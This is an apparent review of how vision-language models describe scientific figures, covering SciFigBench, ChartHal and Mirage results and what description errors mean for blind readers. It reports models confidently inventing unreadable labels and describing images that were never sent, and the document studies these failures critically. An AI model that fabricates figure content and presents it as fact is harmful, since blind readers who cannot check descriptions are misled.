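Each new word of a description depends on the words before it, so an early mistake can lead to others. The model may also rely less on the image as its text grows. Most of the evidence comes from descriptions of photographs. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) analysed 4,989 claims in captions by LLaVA-1.5. Of the objects mentioned in the first claim of a caption, 4.1% were not in the picture. The share rose to 6.8% in the second claim, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% from the fourth onwards.

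Measures that score whole captions can exaggerate this effect. In *Revis* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's hallucination score was 14% when captions were limited to 64 tokens and 31% when they were limited to 512. But the score is the share of captions with at least one invented object, so it would rise with length even if later claims were as accurate as earlier ones.

Models may start inventing details when they run out of things they can recognise but keep adding to the answer to make it complete, so length itself may not be the cause. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) reach this conclusion in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*. They gave three small models two sentences about a photograph and asked for other details, and invented objects appeared earlier in the answers. The same happened when they cropped the photographs to about a third of their area. If their explanation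 is right, a model should be less likely to invent details while a diagram still has real arrows left to report, but asking for a long description of a simple flowchart could have the same effect as cropping the photographs.

Guo and colleagues tested shorter outputs directly on diagrams. Instead of producing one long list, the model first listed the nodes, then listed the edges in separate answers, each covering the edges leaving about three nodes. The table shows the effect on Edge F1 for the synthetic diagrams in Knossos.

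| Model | One long list | Shorter answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 81.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B trained on Knossos | 80.0% | 91.6% |

The trained model improved greatly, but shorter answers may not be the only reason. Each request also told the model which nodes to look at, which could help by itself. The untrained version gained only three points, so most of its errors have some other cause. GPT-5.6 did worse with shorter answers, so long outputs are unlikely to be its main problem. Its scores fall on the hardest diagrams, where the lists are longest, but this is probably because those diagrams also have more crossings and more lines close together.

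## What do models do when a figure is unreadable or a caption is false?

The errors described so far come from legible figures, but models also receive tilted scans, smudged labels and captions that belong to a different figure. A careful human would say that a label is illegible or that the caption doesn't match. To find out whether models do the same, Oamen and colleagues built SciFigBench, released in August 2026. It contains 250 charts from 187 papers on language processing and machine learning: 99 bar charts, 99 line plots and 52 pie charts. They tested eight models on clean charts, damaged charts and charts with misleading text.

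### Descriptions of clean and damaged charts

Each model first described every chart. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, compared the description with the image and with an expert's description, using a checklist of 14 items for bar charts, 15 for line plots and 11 for pie charts. A serious error or omission costs 5 penalty points and a minor one costs 2. Problems of clarity cost half as much. With P as the total penalty and N as the number of items on the checklist,

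score = 100 − 100 × P ÷ (5 × N)

and no score falls below zero. Suppose a description of a bar chart gives one method's result to another, which is a serious error, and leaves out a minor detail. P is then 7, and the score is 90.

GPT-5.2 averaged 91.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90.2, so a typical description by either contains roughly one serious error. Their most common mistake was attaching a value, colour or label to the wrong part of the chart, which GPT-5.2 did about once every two descriptions. Omissions came next, then wrong numbers and wrong trends. Phi-4 Multimodal, the weakest model, mainly left things out. In Oamen and colleagues' results, the two best models did worst on line plots, with 87.8 and 85.1, compared with 90.0 each on pie charts, although the paper says pie charts were the hardest for all models.

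These scores are a poor guide to invented content. People checked 120 of the descriptions and found invented content in 30, of which GPT-4o had flagged only two. The absolute scores are also doubtful. In the same sample, people rated GPT-5.2's descriptions 25.6 points higher than GPT-4o did. The maximum score was 100, so GPT-4o's average for GPT-5.2 in that sample was at most 74.4, far below the 91.6 it gave on the full set. Oamen and colleagues don't explain the difference. GPT-4o's ranking of the models is more dependable because it largely matched people's, though the sample covered only four models.

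The researchers then damaged the images or showed the model the whole page of the paper. The table gives the average description scores.

| Model | Clean | Low contrast | Rotated by 15° | Whole page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 87.0 | 70.2 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 85.1 | 72.0 | 83.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.4 | 75.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.8 | 77.8 | 65.3 | 77.2 |
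| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 76.0 | 61.9 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 74.4 | 75.7 | 58.2 | 68.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.1 | 61.5 | 49.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 62.2 | 64.7 | 43.7 | 31.3 |

Rotation lowered the better models' scores the most, although a person can easily read a chart tilted by 15 degrees. Oamen and colleagues report an average loss of 19.4 points, mostly from omissions, wrong labels and structural mistakes. The averages in their table give a loss of 18.4 points, probably because the scores for unaltered charts cover all 250 charts and the others only 100.

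In the paper's table, GPT-5.2 lost 13.8 points on whole pages and Gemma lost 33.7, nearly half its score. Only Qwen3-VL-235B's loss was as small as the 2 to 5 points that the text reports for most models and calls "modest". Cropping the page to the figure before asking for a description is therefore worthwhile, even with a strong model.

### Labels that nobody can read

In the central test, the researchers blurred one piece of text in each chart. Text-recognition software located the words and numbers, GPT-4o proposed which one to hide, and people confirmed that choice or picked something better. In 228 charts, nothing else in the image revealed the hidden text, but in another 215 a viewer could work it out, for example from an axis that reads 0, 10, a smudge, 30. The models then answered a question that depended on the hidden text, with no hint that anything was wrong.

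One chart has a category called "Academic Funding". GPT-5.2 described the original chart correctly and could reason about it. After the researchers blurred the label, GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that appears nowhere in the chart. It expressed no doubt, when it should have said the label was unreadable.

GPT-4o graded each reply on whether it acknowledged the problem, whether it gave a specific answer, and whether that answer was right. For example, "Customer Support" is a specific but wrong answer that doesn't acknowledge the problem. The first column below shows the percentage of replies in which each model acknowledged the problem when the label was unrecoverable. The second shows the percentage of each model's specific answers that were right on charts where context revealed the hidden text.

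| Model | Acknowledged the problem | Right when context revealed the text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 59 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 15 | 29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7 | 22 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 7 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8 | 14 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 5 | 15 |

GPT-5.2 scores 1.4 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on clean descriptions but 63 points lower on reporting illegible labels. Someone choosing between them on description quality alone would pick GPT-5.2, which almost never reports an illegible label. One figure caption in the paper gives Gemini's reporting rate as 90%, but the results table and the text both give 71%.

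The paper's claim that GPT-5.2 "hallucinates unreadable content in 96% of cases" is stronger than the measurement supports. The 96% counts every reply that gave a specific answer, including correct guesses and replies such as "the label is blurred but appears to be X". GPT-5.2 acknowledged that the label was unreadable in 8% of cases, and because the two figures add up to 104%, at least half of those acknowledgements also included a guess. Depending on the model, between 5% and 14% of the specific answers about unrecoverable labels were right, so GPT-5.2 still gave a wrong answer in roughly 83% to 91% of cases.

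Guessing worked much better when the chart contained enough clues. In those cases, GPT-5.2's answers were right 59% of the time, so it can use context, and forbidding it to name blurred labels would prevent useful inferences. But users see only the answer and may be unable to tell whether the model worked it out from the axis or made it up. Gemini's 66% is not quite comparable with GPT-5.2's 59%, because each percentage covers only the cases where the model chose to answer, and a model that declines the difficult ones will get a higher share right.

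Invented labels tend to be plausible, probably because models complete text from learned patterns. In a related test on legible text, *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered characters in printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic texts and asked five open vision-language models to transcribe them. Every model strayed further from the printed text than either of two traditional text-recognition systems. Models may likewise replace unusual labels in a figure, such as gene names or part numbers, with plausible ones, even when the labels are sharp.

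### Direct questions and open descriptions

When the researchers asked for a general description of the blurred charts, GPT-5.2 mentioned the unreadable text in 23% of cases, nearly three times its rate under direct questioning. Oamen and colleagues attribute the difference to training that rewards helpful answers. A reply to "What is the second category?" looks like a failure if it doesn't name the category, but in a description the model can say that one label is illegible and still describe the rest of the chart.

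The explanation is plausible for GPT-5.2 but not for models in general. Gemini acknowledged the problem more often when asked directly (71% of the time) than in descriptions (59%). Gemma, Phi-4 and all three Qwen models did too, though the differences were small and their rates were low in both cases.

For someone who depends on descriptions, the 23% matters more than the 8%. The other 77% of GPT-5.2's descriptions gave the reader no warning that part of the chart was unreadable. Some of those may have left out the label without adding anything false.

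### Figures that never arrive

Sometimes an upload fails and the model receives a question about a figure without the figure. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about images in 20 categories across medicine, science and everyday life, and sent them to models without the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With the kind of extra instructions that benchmarks commonly add, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

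A correct answer doesn't prove that a model used the image. On six widely used image and video benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images. The models could get most of the answers from the wording of the questions, general knowledge and patterns in the benchmarks.

OpenAI measured the same behaviour on charts by removing the images from CharXiv, the benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and counting how often a model still tried to answer. The first two results below come from the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and the rest from the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later.

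| Model | Answered without the image |
|---|---|
| o3 | 87% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, flexible answer format | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, strict answer format | 89% |

The drop from o3 to GPT-5 followed training aimed at this problem. OpenAI gave the model tasks with an essential part missing, such as a question whose image had been deleted, and rewarded it for saying that it couldn't complete them. Most of the improvement disappeared within two releases. OpenAI says this was partly because GPT-5.2 followed prompts such as "Only output an integer" and made up a number instead of saying that there was no image. But GPT-5.2 also answered more often than GPT-5.1 when the format was flexible, so strict formats can't be the whole explanation. The two documents may also have used slightly different versions of the test.

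The 89% happens to almost equal GPT-5.2 Thinking's accuracy on CharXiv's reasoning questions when the images are present, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports as 88.7%. Accuracy on complete inputs therefore doesn't indicate what a model will do when the figure is missing. An earlier version's good behaviour doesn't indicate this either, so anyone who relies on it needs to retest after each update by sending a few requests with the figures removed. Software that requires a number or a category should also accept "unreadable".

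### False captions

A model usually receives a figure with some text, which may be wrong. For example, a program that extracts figures from papers can pair a chart with its neighbour's caption. To imitate such errors, Oamen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the captions of 100 charts. About 70% of each new caption stayed correct, including the chart type, axis labels and category names, and the rest was two or three false claims about secondary details. For the museum chart from earlier, such a caption might name both lines correctly but put the 2009 peak at 30,000 visits instead of 42,000.

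The models then described the charts with the false captions attached. For each false claim that a description touched on, the judge decided whether the description agreed with the image or the caption. The first column below shows the share of these claims on which the description agreed with the image. The other three columns cover deliberately flawed questions. The best score in every column is 1.

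| Model | False caption | Absent element | Wrong number | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
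| Phi-4 Multimodal | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both rejected 89% of the false claims, and Phi-4 rejected 5%. Even at that 89% rate, a description that addresses three false claims from a caption has about a 30% chance of repeating at least one (1 − 0.89³), assuming the errors are independent. The two leading models rejected 94% to 95% of the wrong values but only 80% to 84% of the wrong trends, although the samples are small enough that some of that difference could be chance.

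The description score barely reflects whether a model repeats a caption's false claims. All eight models scored higher with a false caption than with no caption, by 0.8 to 10 points. Most of each caption was true and helped the models cover more of the checklist, while the false claims concerned details that the checklist may not mention. Phi-4 scored 61.7 with false captions and 62.2 with real ones, although it repeated nearly every false claim it addressed.

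Oamen and colleagues argue that reliance on captions comes from training rather than weak vision. Their main evidence is that Gemma resists false captions better than Phi-4 "despite scoring lower" on descriptions, but Gemma scored higher, 69.1 against 62.2. Across the eight models, the rankings by description quality and by resistance to false captions have a correlation of 0.95, so models with better vision seem to depend less on the caption.

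Experiments with other kinds of images also suggest that models rely on the text when the image is hard to read. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models with pictures of several objects and prompts that gave the wrong count. The models corrected the count when there were few objects but stopped correcting it as the number grew. If models respond to charts the same way, a false caption would mislead them most on crowded figures, where their descriptions are already least reliable.

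However, *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) found that some older models favoured the image so strongly that they misreported the caption even when asked what it said. Probes of the models' last layers could also detect whether the image and caption agreed. As with arrow direction, a model's hidden states may contain information that its answer doesn't reflect.

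### False premises in questions

The last three columns of the table report scores on questions that GPT-4o wrote and people reviewed. A reply scored 1 for rejecting the fault, 0.5 for hedging and 0 for accepting it. The three examples below, all from the paper, concern one chart of how many factual errors several methods make on different datasets.

- Absent element. How do the results for the MuSiQue dataset compare with the benchmark line at 20? The chart has no benchmark line.
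- Wrong number. Given that one method makes about 20 errors, how does it compare with another? The chart shows 14.
- Unanswerable question. Are the differences between two methods statistically significant? The chart doesn't contain the data needed to tell.

Averaged over the eight models, the scores were 0.47 for absent elements, 0.52 for wrong numbers and 0.86 for unanswerable questions. To answer an unanswerable question, a model has to give information it can't find. When a question has a false premise, the user wants something other than the false detail. For example, the MuSiQue results are in the chart and the number 20 is in the question, so a model can answer without looking for the line. Oamen and colleagues compare this with a 1975 study by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, in which asking eyewitnesses about "the broken headlight" led them to remember one that hadn't been there.

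The paper's claim that absent elements are the most effective deception for all eight models overstates a small difference. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B were slightly worse at rejecting wrong numbers than absent elements, and Phi-4 scored the same on both.

Unanswerable questions may also be easy because of how they are worded. Charts seldom show significance tests or sample sizes, so a model can often reject a question about them without looking at the chart. Gemma scored 0.93 on unanswerable questions but answered only 27% of ordinary reasoning questions about the same charts correctly. *MMOOC* (2026), a benchmark of unanswerable questions about images in general, raises the same concern about some of its own questions. Many of the models it tested, which include some newer than those in SciFigBench, still had difficulty with false premises even in multiple-choice questions.

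The scores in all three columns are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the prompt for these questions told the models to say clearly if something was not present in the figure. Few users would add that instruction.

### ChartHal

An earlier benchmark, *CHARTHAL* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), left that instruction out. It has 12 categories of questions about charts from CharXiv, which combine three question types (descriptive, reasoning and open-ended) with four relations to the chart (answerable, irrelevant to it, about something it lacks, or based on a statement it contradicts). OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the questions, and people corrected them and removed the bad ones, which left 1,062. The table shows the percentage of acceptable replies for some of the 15 models tested.

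| Model | Irrelevant | Absent | Contradicted | Answerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65 | 70 | 19 | 51 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 | 53 | 50 | 59 | 49 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 31 | 17 | 68 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 37 | 7 | 54 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 16 | 9 | 80 | 27 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 12 | 2 | 67 | 22 |

Models failed most often on contradicted premises, and six of the nine open models handled none of them acceptably. Most models found open-ended questions harder than the other two types. More reasoning made almost no difference, as GPT-5 scored 34% at both its default and high reasoning settings.

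The marking is strict, so a model can fail without making anything up. Any attempt to answer an irrelevant question counts as a hallucination, even if the model answers correctly from general knowledge. When a question has a contradicted premise, a model fails if it uses the right value without pointing out the mistake. The second rule is easier to defend, because a user who isn't corrected will go on believing the false statement.

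All these models are at least a year old. The gap between GPT-5's 31% on absent elements and GPT-5.2's 0.77 in SciFigBench may reflect real progress, but it may also come from the instruction to point out anything missing or from easier questions. GPT-5.2's behaviour with blurred labels, where it had no such instruction, suggests that the instruction matters a good deal.

### The cost of abstention

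A model abstains when it says that something can't be read or known instead of answering, and it can do this too often. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) defines the goal as answering correctly when the image contains enough information and abstaining when the information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. A change that improves one can easily worsen the other.

ChartHal's overall score shows why results on answerable and unanswerable questions both have to be reported. Of the benchmark's 1,062 questions, 613 are irrelevant to the chart or ask about elements it doesn't contain. A program that always replied "The chart contains no information about this" would probably get all of those right and score about 58%, ahead of every model in the study, despite being useless. GPT-5 mini did best on the answerable questions but also tried to answer almost all the others.

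SciFigBench doesn't directly test for excessive caution, since Oamen and colleagues don't report how often models describe a legible label as unreadable. Gemini 3.1 Pro probably doesn't do this often. It had the highest accuracy on ordinary reasoning questions (81.0%, compared with 78.4% for GPT-5.2), and a model that often declined to read clear charts couldn't have scored that high.

Training can also teach a small model to avoid guessing at illegible text without making it much worse at other tasks. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) used identity cards, invoices and prescriptions with simulated blur, low contrast or covered areas, and marked which parts of each remained legible. After training that rewarded it for separating legible text from guesswork, a 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o by about 28 percentage points on answers free of invented text. Its performance on standard tasks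 didn't drop significantly. These documents have more predictable layouts than scientific figures, so the same training might work less well on charts.

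## What do description errors mean for blind and low-vision readers?

Most research papers offer blind readers no usable description of their figures. *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Kumar and Wang, who ran an automated check for alt text on about 20,000 published articles. Only 8.5% passed, and a manual analysis showed that even those did not necessarily describe their figures meaningfully. Raees and colleagues put the share of publications with valid alt text at about 5% in human-computer interaction (HCI), even though researchers in that field study accessibility.

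Inaccessible websites keep some blind readers from reaching the figure at all. *Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics* (Kientsch, Neuhauss and Mallona, 2026) cites an evaluation that found severe accessibility problems on 69.1% of journal websites and 74.8% of data portals in the life sciences. Testers who looked for data with a screen reader succeeded in only 53.3% of their tasks.

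A model that can describe any figure on request therefore fills a large gap. It is also a tempting way for institutions to meet their legal duties.

### Legal duties

In the United States, Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to state and local governments, including public universities and school districts. In 2024 the Department of Justice adopted a rule that their websites and apps must meet version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which require text alternatives for images. The rule covers content that these bodies provide "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements", so it may extend to journals that a university library licenses. Under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a similar rule for organisations that receive its funding.

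In spring 2026, both departments postponed their deadlines by about a year. The dates below come from the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) and the Department of Health and Human Services' rule of the same name (2026).

| Who must comply | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Governments serving 50,000 people or more | April 24, 2026 | April 26, 2027 |
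| Smaller governments and special districts | April 26, 2027 | April 26, 2028 |
| Health department recipients with 15 or more employees | May 11, 2026 | May 11, 2027 |
| Health department recipients with fewer than 15 employees | May 10, 2027 | May 10, 2028 |

The new dates may not be final. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, had asked for more time (*DOJ and HHS Extend Web Accessibility Deadlines to 2027–2028*), but the American Council of the Blind (2026) strongly opposes the delay. According to *Title II Action Needed* (2026), opponents filed a lawsuit on May 27 to reverse the Title II extension. In November, *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement* (Sims, 2026) still treated the extension as in effect. The Department of Justice says it may also propose changes to the substance of its rule. Public bodies still have a general duty to make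 their online services accessible during the delay.

One reason for the delay was that the Department of Justice had expected technology to make compliance easier, but concluded that generative AI doesn't yet reliably fix inaccessible content at scale. A congressman had written to the department that scientific and mathematical material in particular still needs human oversight. An association of schools worried that a rushed deadline would lead to "box-checking". This could easily happen with alt text, because a university could run a model over all its documents and remove every "missing alt text" warning, whether or not the new descriptions were accurate.

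Other countries have accessibility laws too. Raees and colleagues mention the European Accessibility Act and British law as examples.

### Errors that the reader can't see

A sighted person who doubts a description can look at the figure, but a blind person often can't check it independently. The researchers Elavsky and Xiong Bearfield call this "verification disability", and they call having to depend on the output anyway "compelled reliance".

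Blind people have nevertheless developed many ways to catch errors. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, summarise what earlier studies found:

- They learn which mistakes a tool tends to make. Two participants in Chen and colleagues' own study distrusted any number in a description because they knew that models often got numbers wrong.
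- They notice details that don't fit, such as an accordion in a kitchen.
- They use touch or another sense, or photograph an object again from a different angle.
- They run the same image through several apps and look for disagreements.
- They ask a sighted person, especially when a mistake would be serious.

Several of these methods are of little use for a published figure. Readers can't feel the height of a bar on a screen, and photographing a flowchart from another angle reveals nothing new. Checking whether a detail fits the context catches an impossible value, such as an accuracy of 140%, but not a plausible trend attached to the wrong line. Comparing apps takes time, and a sighted colleague may not be available or may not understand the figure.

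Kientsch, a blind bioinformatician, and her colleagues say that AI descriptions are "sometimes excellent" and have made old figures without alt text more usable. They commonly encounter invented labels, misread axis ranges and confident accounts of trends that the data don't support. When they don't have the data or code behind a figure, they use a description only as a first pass, then compare it with other models' output and with colleagues' assessments. They call this a workaround, not a full solution.

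Kientsch and colleagues prefer to give blind readers the evidence behind a figure in a form they can read directly. In one of their examples, a plot shows how many genes were detected in each cell of a blood sample, and a sighted analyst would use it to decide which cells to discard. Kientsch and colleagues replace the plot with a table and a short record of the decision. The median cell has 816 detected genes, and the chosen limits remove 62 cells and leave 2,638. The record also includes the analysts' reasons for choosing those limits and the number of cells a different method would have flagged, which is 173. A blind reader can check the decision against these numbers without trusting anyone's description of the plot. But this requires the original researchers to publish the table, and for most existing figures they haven't.

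### Misplaced trust

People who can't check a description may believe it too readily. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which blind people trusted AI descriptions of social media images too much and noticed only about half the mistakes made by object-recognition software. In another study, blind users were more likely than sighted evaluators to find vision-language models' answers plausible. In *Beyond Being Accurate*, a study of descriptions of 3D models, Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026) blame this on systems that give blind people no accessible way to detect errors, rather than on poor judgement by users.

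Tone is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' study, some participants became suspicious when a description used phrases such as "appears to be". One participant judged a description of a bar chart about alcohol references on Taylor Swift's albums very reliable because it contained no such language, but that description was among those with the most factual errors.

### Several descriptions instead of one

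Chen and colleagues tested whether blind readers would catch more errors if software compared several descriptions for them. They recruited 15 people aged 22 to 57, nine of them totally blind and six with some perception of light. All used screen readers regularly and had experience with AI descriptions. Before the test, they rated such descriptions 4.56 out of 7 for reliability on average.

The researchers chose nine images that they expected to cause trouble. Three were hard for models to interpret, a category that includes maps and graphs, three were poor photographs, and three invited matters of opinion, such as whether a photo looked good. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each described every image three times. Each participant then read about three of the images in each of these forms:

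- a single description
- a list of all nine descriptions
- a combined version, which merged the nine into one text with the alternatives marked (for example, "a marble or glass top") and added a summary of agreements, disagreements and details that only one model mentioned.

For each image, participants had up to four minutes to point out anything unreliable, meaning false, impossible to verify from the image, or an opinion. The researchers then checked what the participants had flagged. Each column of the table covers 45 readings, three by each participant.

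| | Single description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything flagged | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| False claims correctly flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Unverifiable claims correctly flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

With a single description, participants caught only seven false claims in 45 readings, even though the researchers had picked difficult images. Of the 24 items they flagged, 13 concerned missing detail. The combined version increased the total flagged 4.9 times and the number of false claims caught ninefold. On the three images that were hard for models to interpret, participants correctly flagged 4 false claims with a single description, 18 with the list and 29 with the combined version.

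These gains are partly due to participants having more text to criticise, because nine descriptions contain more false claims than one. The counts also don't show what share of the errors participants found. Lower trust was appropriate for these images, but a version that lowered trust in accurate descriptions just as much would be less useful. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

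Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred variations over a single description, and 11 ranked the summary first among the formats. The full list was unpopular because a screen reader presents text in sequence, so people had to remember each description while listening to the next.

A more serious weakness is that comparing descriptions, like using a panel of judge models, can't reveal an error that all the models make. When participants had several descriptions, they took disagreement as the sign of a problem in about 95% of the claims they flagged. One said that the list of agreements made her feel "pretty secure". If all three models reverse the same arrow, the software will list the reversed arrow as an agreement, and the reader will have more reason to believe it.

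### Numbers and explanations

Another way to help readers is to say where each claim comes from. In *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, Eliza and Rahman (July 2026) asked models to do this for 102 charts. The charts came from VisText, the website Our World in Data, a collection of HCI papers and a gallery of charts designed for screen readers. Each chart also had some accessible information, such as a data table, a caption or existing alt text, which the researchers call the context.

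GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout each described every chart under four conditions, producing 1,224 descriptions in total. The conditions were image and context, context only, image only, and image plus a statement that context existed but had been withheld. The models had to label each claim "direct" if the input supported it explicitly, "derived" if it required analysis, or "speculative" if it relied on outside knowledge.

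Eliza and Rahman then extracted the numbers from the direct claims about 76 charts for which they had machine-readable data. A number matched if it was within 0.5 or 2%, whichever was larger, of a value in the source. Of the 4,210 numbers, 3,264 (77.5%) matched. The match rates were 79.7% for Gemini, 79.0% for GPT and 71.3% for Llama.

The 77.5% result is not the share of claims that were true, because the test checks each number on its own, not what the description says about it. If a description of the museum chart swaps tourists and residents, every number still matches the table, but the statements are false. The tolerance can also hide errors on small scales, since an unemployment rate of 4.5% would match a true value of 4.1%.

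An unmatched number may also be correct. The instructions allowed models to label some calculations as direct, and a correctly calculated difference may not appear anywhere in the table. The source data can also differ from the chart. For example, two of the models correctly counted 342 penguins in a scatterplot. The source table listed 344, but two penguins had missing measurements and so did not appear in the plot. The 2% tolerance would accept 342, but an exact comparison would mark it as an error.

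There is some evidence that misreading the image was not the main reason for the mismatches. Two of the four conditions gave the models the source data, which should have prevented most mismatches if misreading were the main problem. But adding the context to the image raised the match rate by only 4.5 percentage points for GPT and 6.6 for Llama, with no clear change for Gemini. Some of the remaining mismatches may be correct calculations, and others may be copying mistakes or invented numbers, but the automated test can't distinguish between them.

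The models were asked to include a section on why the data matter in the real world, and they labelled 73.9% of the claims there as speculative, compared with 13.8% in the section that introduced the chart. A speculative claim can be true, and a model that labels outside knowledge is more helpful than one that presents it as part of the chart. Many blind readers would still prefer to leave this section out, judging by Lundgard and Satyanarayan's survey on the four levels of description.

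The labels are hard to rely on because the model that generates a claim also labels it, and Eliza and Rahman did not check the labels independently. A false claim marked "direct" could mislead readers more than the same claim with no label. The researchers suggest linking each claim to a table row, a passage or an outside source that the reader can inspect.

Telling the models that context had been withheld did not reliably make them more careful. Neither the share of speculative claims nor the researchers' counts of cautious wording rose consistently. GPT and Gemini labelled more claims as direct, by 3.5 and 5.5 percentage points. All three models also rated the information they had higher. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT's average rating rose from 1.83 to 2.86, although it had the same image. The two prompts differed in other wording too, so the statement about missing context may not have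 caused these changes. But a warning of this kind clearly can't replace an explicit instruction to abstain, which Eliza and Rahman did not test. They also did not ask blind readers to use the descriptions.

### Compared with what people write

A description with errors may still be better than the realistic alternative. At universities, disability services staff often write alt text for students, including for papers in fields they don't know. Raees and colleagues tested how ChatGPT-4o affects the work of 12 such staff, who rated their own knowledge of human-computer interaction at about 2 out of 5.

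The researchers selected 16 figures from four HCI papers. Each participant wrote alt text for four figures from one paper without AI, then for four from another paper with ChatGPT. Without AI, everyone used the full 50 minutes and two people didn't finish. With ChatGPT, everyone finished within 20 minutes. The AI-assisted descriptions were longer, averaging 141 words instead of 104.

Eleven people with expertise in HCI then rated some of the descriptions from 1 to 5, without being told how each was written.

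| Quality | Staff alone | Staff with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.73 | 4.27 |
| Completeness | 3.80 | 4.41 |
| Clarity | 3.60 | 4.24 |
| Effectiveness | 3.17 | 4.15 |
| Descriptiveness | 3.16 | 4.15 |

The AI-assisted descriptions did better on every measure. The largest differences were in effectiveness and descriptiveness, and the smallest was in accuracy. For figures of moderate complexity, the experts rated the staff's own descriptions slightly more accurate (4.43 against 4.27). Raees and colleagues attribute this result to chance.

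One pair of descriptions shows what the experts preferred. A bar chart compared how well people could recognise distorted text with and without knowing it beforehand. A staff member working alone wrote that prior knowledge helped with every distortion. The AI-assisted version included this point, listed the eight distortions and gave approximate values, such as 90% with prior knowledge and 70% without for one of them. A student could learn much more from the second version, but the model could have misread any of the added values.

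The accuracy ratings are weaker evidence of accuracy than their name suggests. Experts saw the figure, its caption, and the paper's title and abstract, but not the full paper unless they looked it up. They gave one overall rating for accuracy and did not check each claim. Two experts seem to have disagreed about the same AI-assisted description of where small devices were placed in three classrooms. One praised it for describing the positions clearly. The other pointed out that, in one classroom, it put all the devices at the centre of their groups when some were at the end. A reader who can't see the figure would be unable to tell which expert was right.

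The experts also rated 24 of the better descriptions rather than a typical sample. Raees and colleagues dropped four figures because some of the alt text was missing or incomplete. For each of the other 12, they scored six descriptions themselves and chose one that a staff member wrote alone and one written with AI assistance. The differences are statistically significant, but the tests seem to treat the 66 ratings in each group as independent, even though they cover only 12 descriptions. The staff also always worked without AI first, so practice may have helped them when they later worked with it.

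Human review offered limited protection. In about 65% of their exchanges with ChatGPT, the staff directly asked it to write alt text, and in fewer than 10% they tried to improve the text. Those who knew least about human-computer interaction tended to accept the output without evaluating it. None of the staff checked in detail whether the alt text agreed with the paper. One of them described the danger for a student who relies on a mistaken description: "they go to their exam and give the wrong answers."

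Even so, the study gives good reason to use AI assistance where the alternative is a hurried description by someone who doesn't understand the figure. It used a model from 2024, and the best current models make fewer mistakes, so the advantage may now be larger. The case is stronger still for the many figures that have no alt text. But a reader given a false description may not know that anything is missing, which would be obvious if there were no description. A label saying that a model wrote the description and nobody checked it would at least warn readers that it could be wrong.

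### A reversed arrow or a missing detail

Some errors must harm readers more than others. Suppose a biology diagram shows that hormone A triggers the release of hormone B. If a description reverses the arrow, a student will conclude that B triggers the release of A and may predict the wrong effect for a drug that blocks either hormone. If the description leaves the arrow out, the student may wonder what triggers B and ask. If it leaves out only the arrow's colour, the student probably loses nothing.

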